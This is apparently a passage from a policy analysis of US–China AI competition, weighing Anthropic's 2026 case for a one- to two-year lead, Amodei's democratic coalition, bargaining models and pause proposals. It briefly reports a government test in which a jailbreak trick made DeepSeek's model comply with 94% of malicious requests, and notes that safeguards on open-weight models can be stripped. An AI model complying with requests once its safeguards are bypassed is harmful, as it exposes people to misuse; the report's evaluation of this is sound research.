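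A country that is behind in AI would probably still look for something to withhold. In 2025, China got results by withholding exports, without any military attack or sabotage. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead would have strong reason to look for other ways its rival depends on it and to exploit them early, while the threat of a cut-off could still slow the leader down.

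## Anthropic's 2026 papers and the dispute over what a one- to two-year lead is worth

During the trade dispute of 2025, the United States was only about six months ahead of China in AI. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues for a longer lead, and says Washington could "lock in" 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in its chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds a foreign policy proposal, a coalition of democracies that would control the AI supply chain and put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage.

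### How the offer changed after 2024

Amodei's 2024 essay described a stick and a carrot but left readers to infer that a bigger lead would bring better terms. Anthropic now says so explicitly, and it has also changed the offer.

| Text | Who receives the offer | When | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | China | Once American victory is certain | Accept safety rules and a cap on computing power |
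| *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | A growing group of countries, the worst adversaries last | As the coalition gains military superiority | Support the coalition; adversaries also stop competing |
| Anthropic, *2028* (May 2026) | Beijing | By 2028, while the lead is still growing | Cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) | Any country that meets the coalition's standards | From the start, beginning with democracies | Coordinate safety rules, deny chips to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression |

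Aschenbrenner imagined one deal after one victory. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", so Washington would presumably use its leverage many times. Each demand could then be much smaller than a permanent cap on China's computing power. But even a small demand fails if the threat behind it is too weak. In the running example, the leader, L, still gets nothing until its chance of winning passes 0.70, and it needs a chance of 0.75 to raise its share to just 0.55.

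Amodei's coalition would put pressure on other countries without threatening war. Members would share chips, chipmaking equipment, intelligence and AI-powered defences, and could approve each other's new medicines faster. Outsiders would lose access to the chips and equipment. Amodei wants the incentive to join to grow steadily.

Exclusion would also affect China's rulers. In the earlier example, they should refuse the coalition's technology if it brought more than a 5.6% annual risk of being overthrown. If exclusion reduced the value of ruling from 1 to 0.8 a year, they could accept an annual risk of up to 9.7%.

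The conditions of membership would probably create a larger risk. Members have to reject the high-tech tyranny that Amodei warned about in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of already practising it in Xinjiang. Amodei promises that every member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", but the party would have to change how it governs before it could join. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" any regimes that never do. His plan therefore seems more like an offer to undecided countries than to Beijing.

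Those countries would also have to trust Washington. On 12 June, the day after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A government deciding whether to build its economy on the coalition's technology would have seen Washington cut off allies as well as rivals.

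### What Anthropic and Amodei argue for and what they assume

Most of Anthropic's paper explains why the United States could gain a long lead. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In another study, the United States has about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors.

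This would be what RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) calls a self-reinforcing advantage, rather than a temporary gain from being first. Anthropic explains the mechanism clearly but doesn't estimate its strength.

Anthropic also has some evidence that China would notice an American lead. In April 2026, it gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic had shown what the model could do without releasing it publicly. A government could prove a secret advantage the same way, at least when the proof consists of repairs to its own software.

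The argument is much less developed on how the lead would produce a settlement. Anthropic doesn't explain what Washington would do if Beijing refused to cooperate. The leverage might come from a military threat, cutting off technology or offering to share it, and these would have very different consequences for both sides. Neither Anthropic nor Amodei discusses whether China's nuclear weapons would protect it, or explains why Beijing should trust this year's terms to last when the American lead is expected to keep growing.

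Anthropic's paper considers how China might try to catch up. Chinese companies could make their own chips, invent more efficient methods, smuggle in American chips, rent them abroad or train on the outputs of American models. The paper leaves out coercive responses such as sabotage, preventive attack and withholding minerals, though Beijing had successfully withheld minerals a year earlier. It warns that America's chance to secure a long lead may not last, but China would have the same period to prevent one.

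Suppose the follower, F, expects the chance that the leader, L, would win to rise to 0.8 next year. If both sides can make counteroffers, L's share will rise from 0.5 to 0.6. F's position is worth 5.0 if it keeps its half forever, but 4.1 if the shift happens. If sabotage reduces F's payoff by 0.3, it is worthwhile when it has more than a one in three chance of permanently preventing the shift. If F instead expects L to make the final offer and take 0.9, a 9% chance is enough. Chinese readers therefore have a stronger reason to interfere when Anthropic promises American readers more "favorable" terms.

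In Anthropic's defence, a lead that grows through chip restrictions would give both governments more time to adjust than a sudden intelligence explosion would. China has also lived with American chip controls for several years without attacking a data centre. But the controls haven't yet produced a lead that threatens to leave China powerless, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

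### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of the present lead mostly fall between four and ten months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months".

The most recent measurement covers hacking. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That gap had "broadly held" by December, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October by the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5,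 released in June, although neither completed the hardest test.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had done much worse. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall and the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A large difference in test scores can therefore correspond to only a few months of development.

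A small performance gap can also correspond to a fairly long delay. In *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such percentages can shrink just because the tests become too easy. If the leading model improves from 80 to 95 points while the model behind it improves from 75 to 92, the gap falls from about 6% to 3%, even if the second model is six months behind both times.

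The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to private benchmarks, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

New models also arrive in jumps, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. If a Chinese model released in October falls between American models from February and June in capability, the gap is eight months when measured from the February model and four when measured from the June model. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's progress and measure the distance between the lines.

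The gap between open and closed models is an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed. American companies also have models that they haven't released to the public, such as Mythos Preview, which was available only to Anthropic's partners. Public releases therefore don't show exactly what either government could use.

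In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could soon widen the gap, leaving Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would still be less than the minimum lead Anthropic wants by 2028.

### From months of lead to military advantage

A month of lead is worth more when AI is improving faster. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic cites findings by the research group METR that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer with a four-month lead has models that can complete tasks twice as long as its follower's models can. With a 12-month lead the tasks are eight times as long, and with a 24-month lead they are 64 times as long.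 If the doubling time fell to two months, a 12-month lead would be enough to produce that 64-fold difference.

A model that can complete a task 64 times as long doesn't make an army 64 times as strong. Officers have to obtain it, trust it and reorganize their work around it. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new capability in weeks, but it also describes a future in which China uses slightly worse models so much more effectively that the balance of power moves in China's favour. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead in models, but its armed forces take 12 months to put a new one into service and China's take three. The American forces would then be using models only three months ahead of China's. If the US lead were six months, their models would be three months behind.

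Measuring the lead in months can also understate the American advantage. Amodei imagines a "country" of 100 million AI geniuses in a data centre, including 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on weapons research. If the United States could run that many with 11 times China's computing power, and each genius needed the same amount, China could run only about nine million. The United States would have a large advantage even if the models were equally good. For a war that depends on the quantity of AI labour, the ratio of computing power may therefore be a better measure than the gap between the best models.

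Amodei suggests that a country three years behind, a longer gap than the lead Anthropic wants, could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. More than four centuries separate those armies. Even at the speed Aschenbrenner expects, a three-year lead would amount to only 30 years of technology. Unless progress is well over ten times as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, Amodei's comparison greatly exaggerates the advantage.

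China also has nuclear weapons, unlike the swordsmen in the analogy. If IAPS is right that dozens of Chinese warheads might survive a first strike, American losses could be very high however badly China's army fought. A one- to two-year lead could give the United States much better cyber defences and a real advantage in a limited conflict, but neither Anthropic nor Amodei shows that it would keep American losses in a war with China low enough for the United States to threaten one over AI rules or trade.

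### Preparing for any outcome

If nobody knows how much a lead will be worth, the United States could concentrate on surviving whatever happens, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend in their Rideout strategy of April 2026. They warn that an all-out race to AGI would be dangerous if both sides expected the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, but they don't propose slowing AI down.

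This goal requires a much smaller advantage than Anthropic's goal does. In the running example, F can credibly threaten L only if L's chance of winning is below 0.4. If better American defences raised F's losses in a war from 0.1 to 0.3, F's threat would be credible only if L's chance of winning were below 0.2. The United States could then resist Chinese demands even if it had fallen well behind.

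Defences can also create leverage, although Frelinger and Mueller don't want them for that purpose. If defences cut L's own losses from 0.2 to 0.1, L's threat becomes credible when its chance of winning reaches 0.6 instead of 0.7. Beijing might therefore find a very resilient America more threatening.

Anthropic could reply that preparation is not enough if a lead becomes overwhelming. A country that had protected its data centres but fallen three years behind might be unable to defend anything else. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts possible futures by whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs and whether China is racing. The danger would be greatest if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, because even a narrow lead could then be decisive. If it is easy to copy, the advantage might not last,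 and protecting society from everyone's AI becomes more important than being first.

So far, Chinese developers have usually caught up within months. Anthropic responds that they depended on smuggled or rented chips and on American models, and that Washington can cut off their access to both. The same essay on geopolitics points out that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching it. Chinese leaders who expected that decision would have good reason to act before Washington made it.

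Anthropic's best argument against a close race is that it discourages companies from testing their models properly and governments from requiring them to. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In one American government test, which used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

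A longer lead over China would remove some of this pressure, but American companies would still be racing each other in the future that Anthropic hopes for. To slow them, Washington would need domestic rules such as the mandatory testing that Amodei proposes, and those could begin without a longer lead.

Careful testing might also help a country compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures success by the benefits left after subtracting the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country whose AI brings gains of 10 but causes losses of 4 is worse off than one that gains 8 and loses 1. Anthropic lists "resilience" as one of four fronts in the competition, but uses the word to mean political stability during economic change and leaves the subject for another time.

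The two approaches are partly compatible. Washington could restrict chips while protecting its networks and power supplies, and both would be useful if China proved hard to deter. The approaches conflict when the government has to choose between a faster AI programme and a safer or less provocative one, a choice that depends on how much officials expect to gain from being first.

### How belief in a first-mover advantage shapes advice

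RAND has watched people make this choice in a series of exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players act as advisers to the American president, in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims it has already built AGI and asks for government support.

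Each exercise lasts about two hours. Girven, also of RAND, writes that the institute had run 52 of them across nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 hours of individual play. That is about 13 players per run, so roughly 80 people would have played Two Moonshots if its groups were of average size.

Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. They also more seriously considered measures that could help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Players who worried most about losing control of AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an "entente with China", although Amodei had used "entente" for a coalition against China.

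The exercises can't show which group was right, because the scenario began with an alarming Chinese programme and all the players advised Washington, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would respond. But the exercises show how a belief about the value of a lead could lead a government towards a race before anyone had established that the belief was true. Predd and his colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Without that ability, officials would depend on companies like the one in the scenario, which was asking for their help.

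### Rules without China

In June 2026, Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University's centre for AI governance made a similar complaint about Anthropic itself, arguing that Amodei's proposals serve the company's commercial interests. They said mandatory testing would burden small companies more than Anthropic, which already does it. Support for export controls might repair its poor relations with the Trump administration, and a reputation for safety would help it sell shares.

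Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls because they would weaken its Chinese competitors. This doesn't refute Amodei, since a company can profit from a correct policy, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources. Yao and Guo's criticism of his safety limits is more relevant to bargaining. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States but allow them against foreign adversaries. To Beijing, such rules would seem to protect Americans while leaving China exposed.

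In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects more directly to leaving countries out. He argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would endanger people whether or not their government had joined Amodei's coalition. Inspectors need to see where the risks are, and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped write. Ryan points out that the nuclear treaties included rivals as well as allies. He wants the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next big advance, with a central role for the countries most exposed to AI-enabled attacks.

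The measured gap gives Ryan's argument some support. If the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a dangerous capability that the coalition tests and restricts today could be available to anyone within about half a year. AISI notes that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards. Widening the gap to two years, as Anthropic hopes, would give hospitals, banks and software companies four times as long to prepare. That would be a substantial benefit even if the lead brought no leverage, but the capability would still become available eventually.

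Including everyone doesn't guarantee that the rules will work. Ryan mentions the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members spent years negotiating a verification system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He takes this as a reason to start earlier. It also suggests why Amodei would begin with countries that already agree, since a small group could adopt common tests while a wider negotiation continued. The two plans conflict mainly over chips. Sharing safety tests with China wouldn't require a coalition to give up anything important, but a coalition that denies China chips can't expect Beijing to see its rules as neutral.

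In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option of a verified pause in the development of the most advanced AI. The proposal would need China's participation, because leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Fudan University researchers argue in a commentary that no major state wants to restrict itself and that developers could continue training in private data centres or on classified networks. They also fear that states could use a corporate campaign for a pause against their rivals.

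An expected American lead might make China more willing to pause, because a country six months behind has more reason to freeze the gap if it would otherwise fall two years behind. But the United States then has less reason to agree. In the example above, F would give up as much as 0.9 to prevent the shift, and L would lose the same 0.9 by stopping it, so neither can compensate the other and still gain. A deal is possible only if the pause brings something else that both value, such as a lower risk of losing control of AI. If avoiding that risk is worth 0.2 to each side, they have 0.4 to divide.
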